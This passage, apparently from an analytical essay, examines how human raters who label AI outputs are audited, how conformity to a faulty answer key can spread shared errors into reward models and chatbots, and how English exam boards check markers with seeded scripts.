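The details above come from an unusually open period. Chalkidis examined about three years of documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and updated the survey in September 2025. Nearly all the information about hiring, training and screening raters came from the early papers. Chalkidis found nothing further on how OpenAI selected raters for GPT-4 and its successors. The documents on Alibaba's Qwen and Google's openly released Gemma models described no selection process.

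According to Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, data work platforms hire and manage the workers, who choose between model outputs and look for safety weaknesses, among other tasks. Google's Gemini documents mention best practices for such work and a concern for diversity on some projects, but give no specifics about tests for raters. Developers may still use demanding tests, but outsiders can't compare the pass marks or see how often the people who wrote the answer keys agree with each other.

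Outsourcing also adds people between the rater and the researcher. On the summaries project, a puzzled rater could ask a researcher on a video call. When a vendor manages the work, the auditor may be another contractor who has read the client's guidelines but has to infer what the client would want in cases the guidelines don't cover.

### The companies in between

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier (owned by Scale AI), DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers that recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to do this work for clients such as OpenAI and Meta, at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more.

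Some contractors write the grading standard instead of trying to match it. In its job listing *AI Rater Guidelines Writer (Linguist / Instructional Designer)*, Mercor promises educators that their standards "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against". An advertisement is weak evidence of how much say these contractors have, since the client can presumably still reject a rubric. But if experts do write the standard, a developer who wants to check it needs other experts in the same field.

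Elsewhere the work is closer to applying a policy. A worker who joined the contractor GlobalLogic in 2024 and worked on projects including Google's Gemini told The Guardian that the job was to choose the response that best fitted the guidelines and rate any violations. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a post on a sociologist's website, quotes the account. Raters who choose the response that fits the guidelines even though they prefer the other are following instructions rather than conforming.

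According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters of specialised answers to pass a task on if they lacked the "critical expertise" to judge it, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. If the auditor doesn't understand the rest either, the rater and auditor can agree on tone and layout while both miss, for example, a chemistry error.

### Looking for raters who use AI

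Much recent reporting on audits concerns whether raters did the work at all. Contractors who review other contractors for OpenAI look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, according to Cox. They are instructed to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. One contractor said that people lost work over AI use "all the time". Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

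Developers have good reason to enforce this rule, because they are paying for human judgement and a rater who pastes in a chatbot's answer supplies none. One contractor, who was dismissed over the "authenticity" of their work, admitted to Cox that they had used AI for "a little boost".

The number of people wrongly removed depends on figures that neither OpenAI nor its vendors have published. Suppose a project has 10,000 contractors, of whom 1,000 use AI. If reviewers suspect 80% of those who use AI and 5% of the rest, they will suspect 800 people who used AI and 450 who did not. More than a third of the suspects would be innocent, so a second check before removal would matter a great deal.

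An honest rater who worries about such suspicion may start to write for the reviewer by leaving out dashes or waiting before submitting. This needn't change which reply the rater prefers, but it means the audit can affect the written critique as well as the score, and developers may use both. Time targets press raters to submit sooner, so a rater can miss the vendor's target and still seem too fast to the reviewer.

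### When a model checks the rater

OpenAI's instructions to its contractors ban AI detectors as unreliable. They also forbid reviewers to use AI, including Grammarly and AI translation, to review work or write feedback. If the rater and the reviewer both consulted similar models, they could agree because the models gave similar answers, and the audit would reveal little about whether either person had thought about the task.

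Other companies give models a larger role. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 mentions classifiers, built from language models, that select "high-quality prompts and responses". Chalkidis calls the description vague, and it doesn't show whether Meta used the classifiers on preference labels or to score raters. Mercor told Cox that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, but didn't explain how much the tools decide on their own.

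Using a model to check raters can raise the average accuracy of labels but discard many of the most useful ones, where the rater is right and the model is wrong. Suppose a rater is right on 90% of two-answer tasks and a model on 80%, and that their errors are independent. If the developer keeps only the labels on which the two agree, it keeps 74% of the labels, and 97% of those are correct. But the rater was right on 69% of the discarded labels.

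The incentive is worse if the model's answers also determine the rater's quality score. The honest rater would score 74%, while a rater who secretly asked a similar model might score well over 90% by making the same mistakes as the auditor. A ban on AI use would be hard to maintain because the people who broke it would have the best scores. To reduce the problem, the developer could have the model pick out disagreements for experts to judge without seeing its answer, and score the rater only on the experts' decisions.

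Raters also suspect that software decides who works. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about being suspended for violating community guidelines. Support sent what looked like a template reply, and the worker went three months without pay until a manager intervened. The worker concluded that an automated flag was the only reason for the suspension, but this is a guess made without a full explanation from the vendor. According to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, a team led by the researcher Ter Hoeven interviewed 137 data workers in Europe and found that algorithms decide whether platform workers get a task and sometimes what it pays, often in ways the workers can't see.

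### Unclear and shifting standards

AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked workers in a survey whether their employer clearly stated the metrics for staying in good standing. Half said the metrics were somewhat unclear, and 36% said they were very unclear. These metrics cover speed as well as quality, so the answers don't show how many workers were confused about what a correct label was.

Interviews with 15 of the workers give a better idea of what was unclear. One person who had worked on several platforms said that rejected work typically came with no explanation, which made it impossible to improve. A worker for the staffing firm Digitive never got a clear answer about what the metrics were for. Telus, another vendor, rated its workers each week on quality-control tasks, but one worker said that the training covered only ordinary cases.

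Instructions could also change faster than raters could learn them. A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. Frequent revisions can cause scoring errors too. If a vendor changes a rule on Tuesday and the auditor doesn't learn of it until Thursday, a rater who follows the new rule on Wednesday will lose points.

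By contrast, all 19 InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's anonymous survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. These raters had passed a screening test, worked in a small team and could talk to the researchers. They were also answering a survey from the company that had selected them, while the other account comes from AWU-CWA, a union that wants to improve conditions. The contrast still suggests that raters can understand how to match a researcher's opinion when the researcher is there to explain it.

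An unclear standard can make raters more or less likely to conform. Raters who know neither the rule nor the auditor's habits have no basis for guessing the auditor's answer, so they may as well report what seems true. If they can predict the auditor, they again have an incentive to conform, especially on projects like those a former Outlier worker described, which were "subjective" but which managers liked to call objective.

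### Writing what the reviewer wants to read

*I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay about television workers who train AI, gives one of the more direct accounts of raters adapting their answers. The writer graded an assistant's responses from 1 to 5 and had to justify each grade. Managers wanted raters to copy their justifications word for word from the scoring guidelines, because original wording might disrupt the model's training.

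This is one person's account, told partly for comic effect, and it doesn't show that the writer conformed. The writer was told to copy the reasons and may still have believed every grade. But the practice makes written reasons much less useful as a check. If everyone pastes from the same page of the guidelines, two raters can give opposite grades with equally acceptable reasons, and the auditor can't tell from those reasons how either rater reached the grade.

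The accounts from Outlier, GlobalLogic and Telus show why a rater might try to please an auditor and some of what raters do under pressure. More than 60% of the surveyed workers with time targets at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the target was too short. Skipping changes which labels a project collects, probably by removing long or difficult tasks, but it doesn't involve reporting a false preference. Neither the survey nor the interviews compared workers' labels with their private beliefs, so they can't be used to estimate how many labels workers changed to suit an auditor.

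Developers and vendors could measure whether audits change raters' labels, using records they probably already have. They could compare the next choices of raters who had just lost points for preferring a short reply with those of similar raters whose audits hadn't yet come back. A shift towards long replies in the first group would show that the audit had changed the labels. Asking those raters privately would help show whether they had learned something or given in.

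## How an auditor's errors spread into labels and models

When an employer checks one task in ten against an answer key, a mistake in the key can also change the labels on unchecked tasks. Raters who see a wrong correction may apply it to similar tasks. Raters who keep giving the right answer may lose the work, or software may give their answers less weight. A model trained on the labels can then learn the mistake. Researchers have measured some of these steps separately, and the rest is inference.

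### Raters carry corrections over to other tasks

Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, tested how feedback on gold items affects the rest of a rater's work. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave one of four labels to each product they were shown from an online retailer's search results. "Matching" meant the product was what the searcher most likely wanted, such as an iPhone for the search "iphone". "Not Matching" meant it was related but different, such as an iPhone case. The other labels were "Off Topic" and "Spam".

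The retailer's experts had already labelled the products, and the researchers used some of those labels as gold items. Each worker had to pass a training round of 20 gold items, and then saw five more for every 20 ordinary products. A worker who made a mistake saw the correct answer and the reason for it. The system warned workers whose accuracy fell too low, then blocked them.

The researchers split 255 workers at random into five groups, of whom 149 did the training and 116 passed. Every group labelled the same ordinary products, and 82.67% of these were "Not Matching". Only the mix of answers among the gold items differed:

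| Gold items that were "Matching" | Gold items that were "Not Matching" | Workers' average accuracy | "Not Matching" products labelled correctly | "Not Matching" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72.7% | 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 90.9% |
| 58% | 23.3% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 89.5% |
| 45.3% | 47.3% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 93.0% |
| 34.7% | 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 91.7% |
| 12.7% | 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 91.5% |

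Workers seem to have learned from the gold items which answer to expect. Those who rarely saw "Not Matching" among the gold items mislabelled almost 30% of the ordinary products for which it was the correct label, while those who saw it most of the time mislabelled 17%. The second group's higher accuracy doesn't show that they read more carefully, because someone who labelled everything "Not Matching" would have been right 82.67% of the time, more often than the average worker in any group.

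The researchers also collected five answers per product and took the majority. The majority was most accurate in the group with the most even mix of gold items, where it was right 87.67% of the time. In the group with 84% "Not Matching" gold, individual workers were more accurate, but the majority was right only 85% of the time. Combining answers therefore added almost 13 points in the first group and six in the second. The gain was probably smaller in the second group because workers who had come to expect "Not Matching" overlooked the same exceptions, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make.

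The experiment varied the mix of gold answers but not their correctness. It therefore supports the claim that feedback on gold items changes labels nobody checks, but we can only infer that a false correction would do the same. The measured effect also has other possible causes. Each group ended with only 17 to 37 workers who had passed the training, and blocking may have changed who stayed. The share of "Off Topic" gold items also varied between groups, and some workers may have remembered earlier versions of the task in which about 80% of the answers were "Matching".

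A false correction that comes with a reason could spread further than a shift in the mix. Suppose one gold item in 50 wrongly says that a phone case matches a search for "iphone", and explains that accessories count. If accessories make up a tenth of the products and raters apply this explanation to all of them, a mistake in 2% of the key can spoil 10% of the labels. An employer could test this by planting such an error in the key for half of the raters and comparing how the two halves label accessories that nobody checks.

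### Raters who disagree leave the project

A faulty key can change a project's labels even if no rater changes an answer. In the earlier example, long, confident and wrong replies fool the auditor on a fifth of the tasks. Suppose half of a project's raters are accurate and the other half honestly prefer long replies, so they give the same answers as the conforming rater. With 50 checks and a pass mark of 80%, about 38% of the accurate raters pass, compared with about 63% of the others.

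If nobody new joins, the raters who prefer long replies make up 62% of the project after one round of checks and 73% after two. On the misleading tasks, the share of correct individual labels falls from 50% to 39% and then to 29%. If the employer uses the majority label from five raters, the share of correct results falls faster, from 50% to 30% and then to 15%, because the remaining accurate raters are usually outvoted.

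Employers do remove raters with low scores, but these figures are arithmetic, not measurements of a real project.

### Low scores reduce a rater's vote

An employer who keeps the low scorers may still count their answers for less. Kühne and Böhm, in *Protecting the Dawid-Skene Algorithm against Low-Competence Raters and Collusion Attacks*, give the best weight for a rater who is right with probability c on two-answer tasks, provided that raters err independently:

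weight = log(c / (1 − c))

A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, one who is right 80% of the time gets 1.39, and one who flips a coin gets zero. Le and colleagues cite work by Ipeirotis in which weighting people by their errors on gold items raised accuracy from 95% to 99.8% on a task about movie ratings.

However, the employer doesn't know c and has to use something like the quality score. The accurate rater in the example is right 95% of the time but scores 77%, which gives a weight of 1.21. A rater who always picks the longer reply is right 80% of the time but scores 84%, which gives a weight of 1.66. The accurate rater would outvote two people who always pick the longer reply if the weights reflected true accuracy, but is outvoted by just one of them when the weights are based on the score.

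Some employers estimate raters' accuracy without an answer key, using the Dawid-Skene algorithm. It estimates the correct answers from the raters' votes, uses those answers to estimate each rater's accuracy, and then uses the accuracies to improve the answers, repeating until the results settle. Kühne and Böhm simulated 50 raters, some of whom colluded by giving the same answer to 30% of the items, regardless of the correct answer. For comparison, they replaced the colluders with raters who made as many mistakes but didn't coordinate.

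The colluders did more damage, even on items they hadn't rated. The algorithm tended to accept their shared answers as correct, so it underestimated the honest raters who had disagreed with them and gave those raters too little weight on all other items.

Raters who have all learned the same auditor's habits could have a similar effect without talking to one another. The effect would probably be weaker, because they would still answer most tasks honestly, whereas the simulated colluders ignored the truth altogether.

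In the simulation, making a random 5% of the items gold almost eliminated the colluders' advantage. But the simulated gold answers were always right, and a key that contained the raters' shared error would confirm it. Kühne and Böhm also found that, where most people rate only a few items, it works better to have experts check the items on which raters agree most, since colluders agree with each other.

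### Why more raters don't remove a shared error

Majority voting works very well when people make different mistakes. If five raters are each right with probability c, and they err independently, the majority is right with probability

10c³(1 − c)² + 5c⁴(1 − c) + c⁵

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five of the raters are right. If each rater is right 80% of the time, the terms sum to 94%.

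Now take five better raters, who would each be right 95% of the time if they reported what they believed. They have all learned that the auditor prefers long replies, so on the misleading fifth of the tasks they all report the opposite of their belief. Their majority is almost always right on the other tasks and almost always wrong on these, so it stays near 80% however many such raters the employer adds:

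| Raters per task | 80% accurate, independent errors | 95% accurate, all honest | 95% accurate, all conforming on misleading tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 95.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 99.3% | 79.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| 11 | 98.8% | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

The employer can't detect this problem by measuring how often raters agree. Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. If both conform on the misleading tasks, both reverse their answers, and two reversed answers match exactly when the originals would have. Pairwise agreement is therefore still 90.5% when everyone conforms. If the two answers are equally common, Krippendorff's alpha is also the same whether raters are honest or conform, at 0.81.

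Agreement can rise as the labels get worse, and an employer who tracked only agreement would then think the training had worked. In a large pool where half of the raters conform on misleading tasks and half answer honestly, two randomly chosen raters agree about 82% of the time. If the honest half leaves or starts conforming, agreement rises to 90.5%, while accuracy on the misleading tasks falls from 50% to 5%.

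### Random and systematic disagreement

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta tested how different kinds of rater error affect a model trained on the labels. Researchers in computational linguistics often took a score of 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, as proof that their labels were good enough, and treated scores between 0.67 and 0.8 as tolerable.

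The researchers made artificial data so that they would know the true labels. Each of the 3,000 items had one feature and one of five labels. The researchers corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored its predictions against the corrupted labels, the only ones a real project would have, and then against the true ones.

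When the simulated raters' mistakes were random, the network scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. It had learned the real pattern and ignored the noise, so it was often marked wrong where the label was wrong. When the raters instead overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappas it looked more accurate than it was. This happened at kappas the field considered tolerable when the relationship between the feature and the label was moderate or strong, and it could happen above 0.8 when the relationship was weak.

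Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in the items on which raters disagree. This can catch one rater who overuses a label when another doesn't, but not a mistake that every rater makes, because they agree on those items. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that errors in labels can bias a study's results even when raters agree closely.

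### How often answer keys are wrong

Employers rarely publish the error rates of their gold items, so the best evidence comes from benchmarks, the tests researchers use to compare AI models. Like gold items, benchmarks have answer keys, and outsiders can often check them.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten popular sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each one, or each one in a sample for the largest sets. The researchers estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits, about 6% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 10% for a set of quick sketches. Many of these labels came from crowds or automated collection, so experts might make fewer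 errors.

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions written by specialists. The research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers then ran their own review, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). The 18% figure would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count.

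The exam's design may have made errors more common. Its writers looked for questions that leading models failed, so a question with a wrong answer key would look hard and stay in when a model answered it correctly. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. A revision might fix a missing assumption rather than a wrong answer, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of the answer key was wrong. On questions whose original wording or answer was faulty, the eight models they tested scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the revisions.

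Physicists found similar problems in six benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had experts examine 308 apparent mistakes, mostly by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. In 194, the question or its answer was faulty, and in 95 the grading program had rejected a correct answer. Only 19 were the model's own mistakes. One faulty question didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and they gave energies that differed by a factor of four.

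Those proportions apply only to apparent mistakes. But the researchers had to exclude at least 86 (43%) of the 202 physics questions they used from Humanity's Last Exam. They repaired or excluded 30 of the 50 questions in a smaller benchmark on condensed matter theory. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the exam's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, partly because the questions had changed. A human specialist scored against the original key could have lost points for the same correct answers.

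Error rates on more ordinary tests are much lower. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, audited 15 benchmark sets and removed 5.3% of their 69,168 items, about half of them because the answer key was wrong. The share removed ranged from 0.6% of a set about culture to 18.2% of a medical set. The audit examined only items that at least one strong model had failed, so it would have missed any error in the key that all the models shared. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong answers in the key to a 28-question high-school statistics exam and none in two exams for older students. One of the wrong answers confused simple random sampling with stratified sampling.

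Some of an auditor's mistakes are one-off slips, which a rater couldn't use to predict the next wrong answer, but others follow a rule. An expert working on *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found many answers that treated percentage growth as if it added the same amount each year. A rater who noticed this could learn to give the wrong answer to every question of this kind. The expert also found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed.

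Gold items for simple tasks probably contain fewer errors than these exams, which were written to be difficult. The exams are a better guide to answer keys for specialised work, where the auditor may also know less than the rater.

### From labels to a reward model

Errors can pass from one dataset to another before anyone trains a model. Land and Bikel (*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 2026) traced wrong labels that benchmark makers had copied unchanged from older datasets. They warn that such errors also reach the data used to train reward models. Of the items their method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. One flagged item, an "easy" question in the reward model test RM-Bench, had a plainly wrong reference answer.

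Reward models usually turn the difference between two replies' scores into a probability with this formula:

P(first reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of first − score of second))

With enough data, the difference between the two replies' scores settles at log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who chose the first reply. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the correct reply ends up 1.39 ahead, compared with 2.94 if only 5% are wrong, so the model still ranks the replies correctly. But if raters who are 95% accurate all conform on the misleading tasks, 95% of the labels there favour the wrong reply. It then ends up 2.94 ahead, the same margin that correct replies get on the other tasks.

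Suppose also that the longer reply is better on every ordinary task. The conforming raters then label the longer reply as better 95% of the time on every kind of task, and a reward model can fit their labels by learning only to prefer the longer reply. It would match 95% of new labels from the same raters. A model that had learned from honest raters which reply is better would also match 95% of their new labels. But the first model would pick the better reply on 80% of tasks and the second on all of them, much as in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation.

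Some direct evidence shows that models learn systematic errors. Northcutt and colleagues compared image classifiers on test photographs whose labels were wrong. Larger models matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller ones did and matched the corrected labels less often, so the more capable models had learned the mistakes better. This evidence comes from image classifiers, though, and the errors didn't come from raters trying to match an auditor.

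In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied a shared error that matters especially for chatbots. They instructed language models to answer assertively or cautiously, and asked people recruited through Prolific to mark factual errors. The researchers marked a subset of the answers themselves and found more errors than the raters did, with the largest gap for assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, although this doesn't show which caused the other.

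The raters were paying attention. In the first part of the study, they marked down answers that belonged to a different question more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them would have passed an attention check. They also had no auditor to please. An answer key written by similar people could therefore contain the same error before anyone has a reason to conform.

In 2026, Fein and colleagues found that reward models preferred blunt wrong answers over hedged ones. This is consistent with the models learning from people who trust confident writing, but the tests didn't trace the bias to particular labels, let alone to an auditor.

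Much of the noise in preference data may have nothing to do with auditors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at how consistently people scored replies to similar prompts. In one dataset, the typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of such pairs. If these inconsistencies are random, more data will reduce their effect. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged 39% of 321,600 human preference labels in a widely used dataset as probably noisy. That figure is the method's estimate, not a count of labels people found to be wrong, and it doesn't show how many errors the raters had in common.

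### From the reward model to the chatbot

When developers train a chatbot with the reward model, they usually add a penalty for departing too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the best possible result makes each reply's new probability proportional to

(old probability) × e^(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that, on a misleading prompt, 10% of the chatbot's replies are long, confident and wrong, the rest are correct, and β is 1. The result depends on which labels the reward model learned from:

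| Labels on misleading prompts | Wrong replies before training | Wrong replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest raters, 5% random errors | 10% | 0.6% |
| Less accurate raters, 20% random errors | 10% | 2.7% |
| Conforming raters | 10% | 68% |

Training still improves the chatbot when the errors are random, but a shared error can turn an occasional fault into the normal reply. With a weaker penalty, the chatbot would shift further toward the replies that the reward model scores higher. Real training rarely reaches the best possible result, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

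There is less evidence for this last step. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary, since the models differed in many other ways. A better test would train two copies of one model on labels that differed only in the raters' bias. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* states that training amplifies a reward model's errors, while *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) says only that distortions in raters' judgement may survive into the trained model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review by statisticians, lists the spread of such errors as one of the field's basic questions.

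A developer may not notice the damage if the same raters judge the finished chatbot. They would choose its long, wrong reply over a correct one 95% of the time, so the chatbot would appear to have improved. Ansari and colleagues warn of a similar problem with benchmarks, because a developer who trains a model to score well on a faulty key may penalize correct reasoning. A small check by specialists who had never seen the answer key could reveal the damage. If they judged the chatbot's replies to 50 misleading prompts, they would expect to find about five wrong before training and 34 after it.

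## Tasks where careful people disagree

An auditor can be wrong only if the correct answer doesn't depend on the auditor's judgment. For example, an auditor can miscount the faces in a photograph. But if raters are applying a company's own rules, the company decides what is correct, and it may have appointed the auditor to decide on its behalf. A rater who works out what that auditor would say is then doing the job well, and a score that rewards this measures the right thing.

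This is the best defence of scoring raters by agreement, and it is correct for much rating work. How much depends on what the employer wants the labels for.

### One view or many

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply a single view set out in the employer's guidelines. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, and the employer keeps the differences. A platform that trains software to enforce its hate speech rules needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that many datasets serve neither purpose because their makers never chose between the two.

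To show the contrast, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful, the second applied detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of hate speech.

| What raters had to go on | Average agreement between two raters | Agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss' kappa) |
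|---|---|---|
| Their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The group with guidelines reached high agreement without an auditor, a score or a bonus, so raters can sometimes be consistent without guessing what a particular person thinks. However, the experiment covered only one task and didn't test whether the raters had interpreted the guidelines correctly.

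The short definition had no measurable effect. Raters who had it disagreed about much the same posts as those giving personal views, which suggests that they fell back on their own opinions. If an employer had picked one rater from each group to write the answer key, the others in that group would have matched it, on average, 94% of the time with detailed guidelines and about 73% of the time with the short definition. With a pass mark of 85%, an employer using the short definition would mostly be dismissing people for their opinions about hate speech.

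### What conforming destroys

When a task has a checkable answer, such as whether a web address belongs to a certain shop, a rater who goes along with a mistaken auditor gives a false label. Someone can discover the error later by visiting the website.

When the task is to apply a policy, matching the auditor's answers does no harm as long as the auditor reads the policy as its writers meant it. But suppose a platform bans slurs but lets users quote them to condemn them, and an auditor misses the exception. A rater who copies the auditor's mistake then outscores one who applies the policy correctly, and the platform removes posts that its rules allow.

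If every rater guesses the auditor's answer, the platform also loses the evidence that something is wrong, because it never sees the disagreement. Röttger and colleagues describe disagreement in prescriptive labelling as a call to action, since either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate.

A rater often can't tell whether the auditor has misread the policy or has heard about a change to it. Following the auditor may then be sensible, especially if the rater can also report doubts through a feedback tool like Meta's.

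When a task asks for raters' own preferences, raters who conform to the auditor's view withhold the information the employer is paying for. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short, warm reply to someone whose dog has died, and 40% prefer practical advice. If the auditor likes the warm reply and most of the minority conform, the labels might split 95 to 5. The majority label stays the same, but a reward model that fits the new split will treat a mild preference as an overwhelming one. If a chatbot initially gave the two replies equally often, training it with the standard formula and a penalty strength of 1 would raise the warm reply's share from 50% to 95%, instead of to 60%. If the auditor prefers practical advice and raters conform to the same extent, even the majority label will be wrong.

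Real tasks mix these kinds. Guidelines always have gaps, as Röttger and colleagues point out, and raters have to fill them with personal judgement. In school exam marking, a lot of judgement can remain even when the rules are detailed and the raters are experts.

### How exam boards check their markers

In England, pupils take GCSE exams at about 16 and A levels at about 18, and four main exam boards pay examiners to mark them. According to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide from the exams regulator Ofqual, examiners average 20 years of teaching and 10 years of examining. Each must mark a sample of real answers to the required standard before starting.

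The boards then check most on-screen marking with "seeds", which work like honeypots. Senior examiners choose some real answers and agree a mark for each. The software mixes these into an examiner's work, where they typically make up about 5% of the answers, and the examiner can't tell which they are. An examiner whose mark is too far from the agreed one may have to stop and retrain, and the board may recheck their earlier marking. Tes, a magazine for teachers, reports that the software automatically stops the examiner from marking that question, and that an examiner who is stopped too often may not be allowed to mark it again.

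The exam boards call the agreed mark "definitive", but have no single procedure for setting it. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* explains that senior examiners may consult one another or act alone. In *Marking consistency metrics*, a study for Ofqual, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira found that the boards keep no formal record of who decided each mark. The researchers add that the definitive mark may be wrong if most examiners choose a different one.

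An examiner's mark can differ from the definitive mark within a tolerance, which *Estimation of inter-rater reliability* (2013) defines as a range of acceptable differences between markers. In that study, markers' average differences were within tolerance on papers with short answers, but more markers fell outside it on papers with long answers.

### Mathematics and English

Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million marks from summer 2017, nearly all of them on seeds, to estimate how often students receive the definitive grade. This is the grade a student would get if every answer received the senior examiners' mark. They estimated the chance at 96% for a mathematics qualification and 52% for one in English language and literature. In every subject, at least 95% of students would be within one grade of the definitive grade.

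Two experienced examiners can give an essay different marks and both have good reasons. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, from the higher education think tank HEPI, nevertheless treats the "definitive" grade as the only right one. Rhead and colleagues note that the exam boards record only one acceptable mark per answer, and that the chances of receiving the definitive grade would be higher if the other acceptable marks counted too. The 52% figure for English therefore means that many students' grades depended on who marked them, not that 48% of the grades were mistakes. This still matters to a student just short of a university's entry requirement.

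The figures also depend on how far apart the grade boundaries are. Suppose total marks vary around the definitive mark with a standard deviation of four. A student whose definitive mark is in the middle of a grade ten marks wide will receive that grade about 79% of the time. If the grade is 20 marks wide, the chance is about 99%, although the marking is no better.

In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues looked at why examiners disagree. They separated errors, such as missing a page or misreading a word, from uncertainty about what a student meant or what the mark scheme counts as good. Of the 56 difficult English answers they discussed with senior examiners, 46 involved uncertainty about the mark scheme. A typical problem was an essay with good language but poor paragraphing, where the scheme didn't specify how to weigh the two. More training can reduce the errors,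 but the examiners in such a case already know the scheme, so someone has to decide what it should reward.

### When a whole team differs from its senior examiner

Holmes, Morin and colleagues, in *Marking consistency studies*, had teams of up to eight examiners mark the same 100 scripts. Each team included the principal examiner, who sets the standard for the paper. The researchers could therefore compare the other examiners with the principal examiner, and then with the team's median mark. These are the results for the 2017 GCSE papers, as percentages of the marks available:

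| Paper and exam board | Others' average difference from the principal examiner | Spread around the principal examiner (standard deviation) | Spread around the team's median (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English literature, AQA | +6.9 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| English literature, OCR | +7.0 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| English literature, Pearson | −6.3 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| English literature, WJEC | −2.6 | 8.9 | 6.2 |
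| Mathematics, AQA | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics, OCR | +0.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Mathematics, Pearson | −0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

In mathematics it hardly matters whose marks serve as the key. In English literature, two teams were about seven points more generous than their principal examiner and one was six points harsher. (The spread around the median is bound to be somewhat smaller, because every examiner's own mark helps to set the median.)

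The differences might have been even larger if the researchers had not left out examiners whose marking the principal examiners rated as "problematic". They excluded six of the 27 non-principal examiners in GCSE English literature and none of the 21 in mathematics.

The table can't show who was right, since the teams may have misunderstood the standard or the principal examiners may have drifted from it in the eight months since the exams. But if the principal examiner alone had marked the seeds, the system would have counted every one of these differences as the team's error.

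Seeds also make marking look more consistent than it is. On the papers that both studies covered, marks varied 36% more in this experiment than on the boards' seeds. Holmes and colleagues think one reason is that boards choose fairly unambiguous answers as seeds, though examiners may also have taken less care in the experiment, where no student's grade was at stake.

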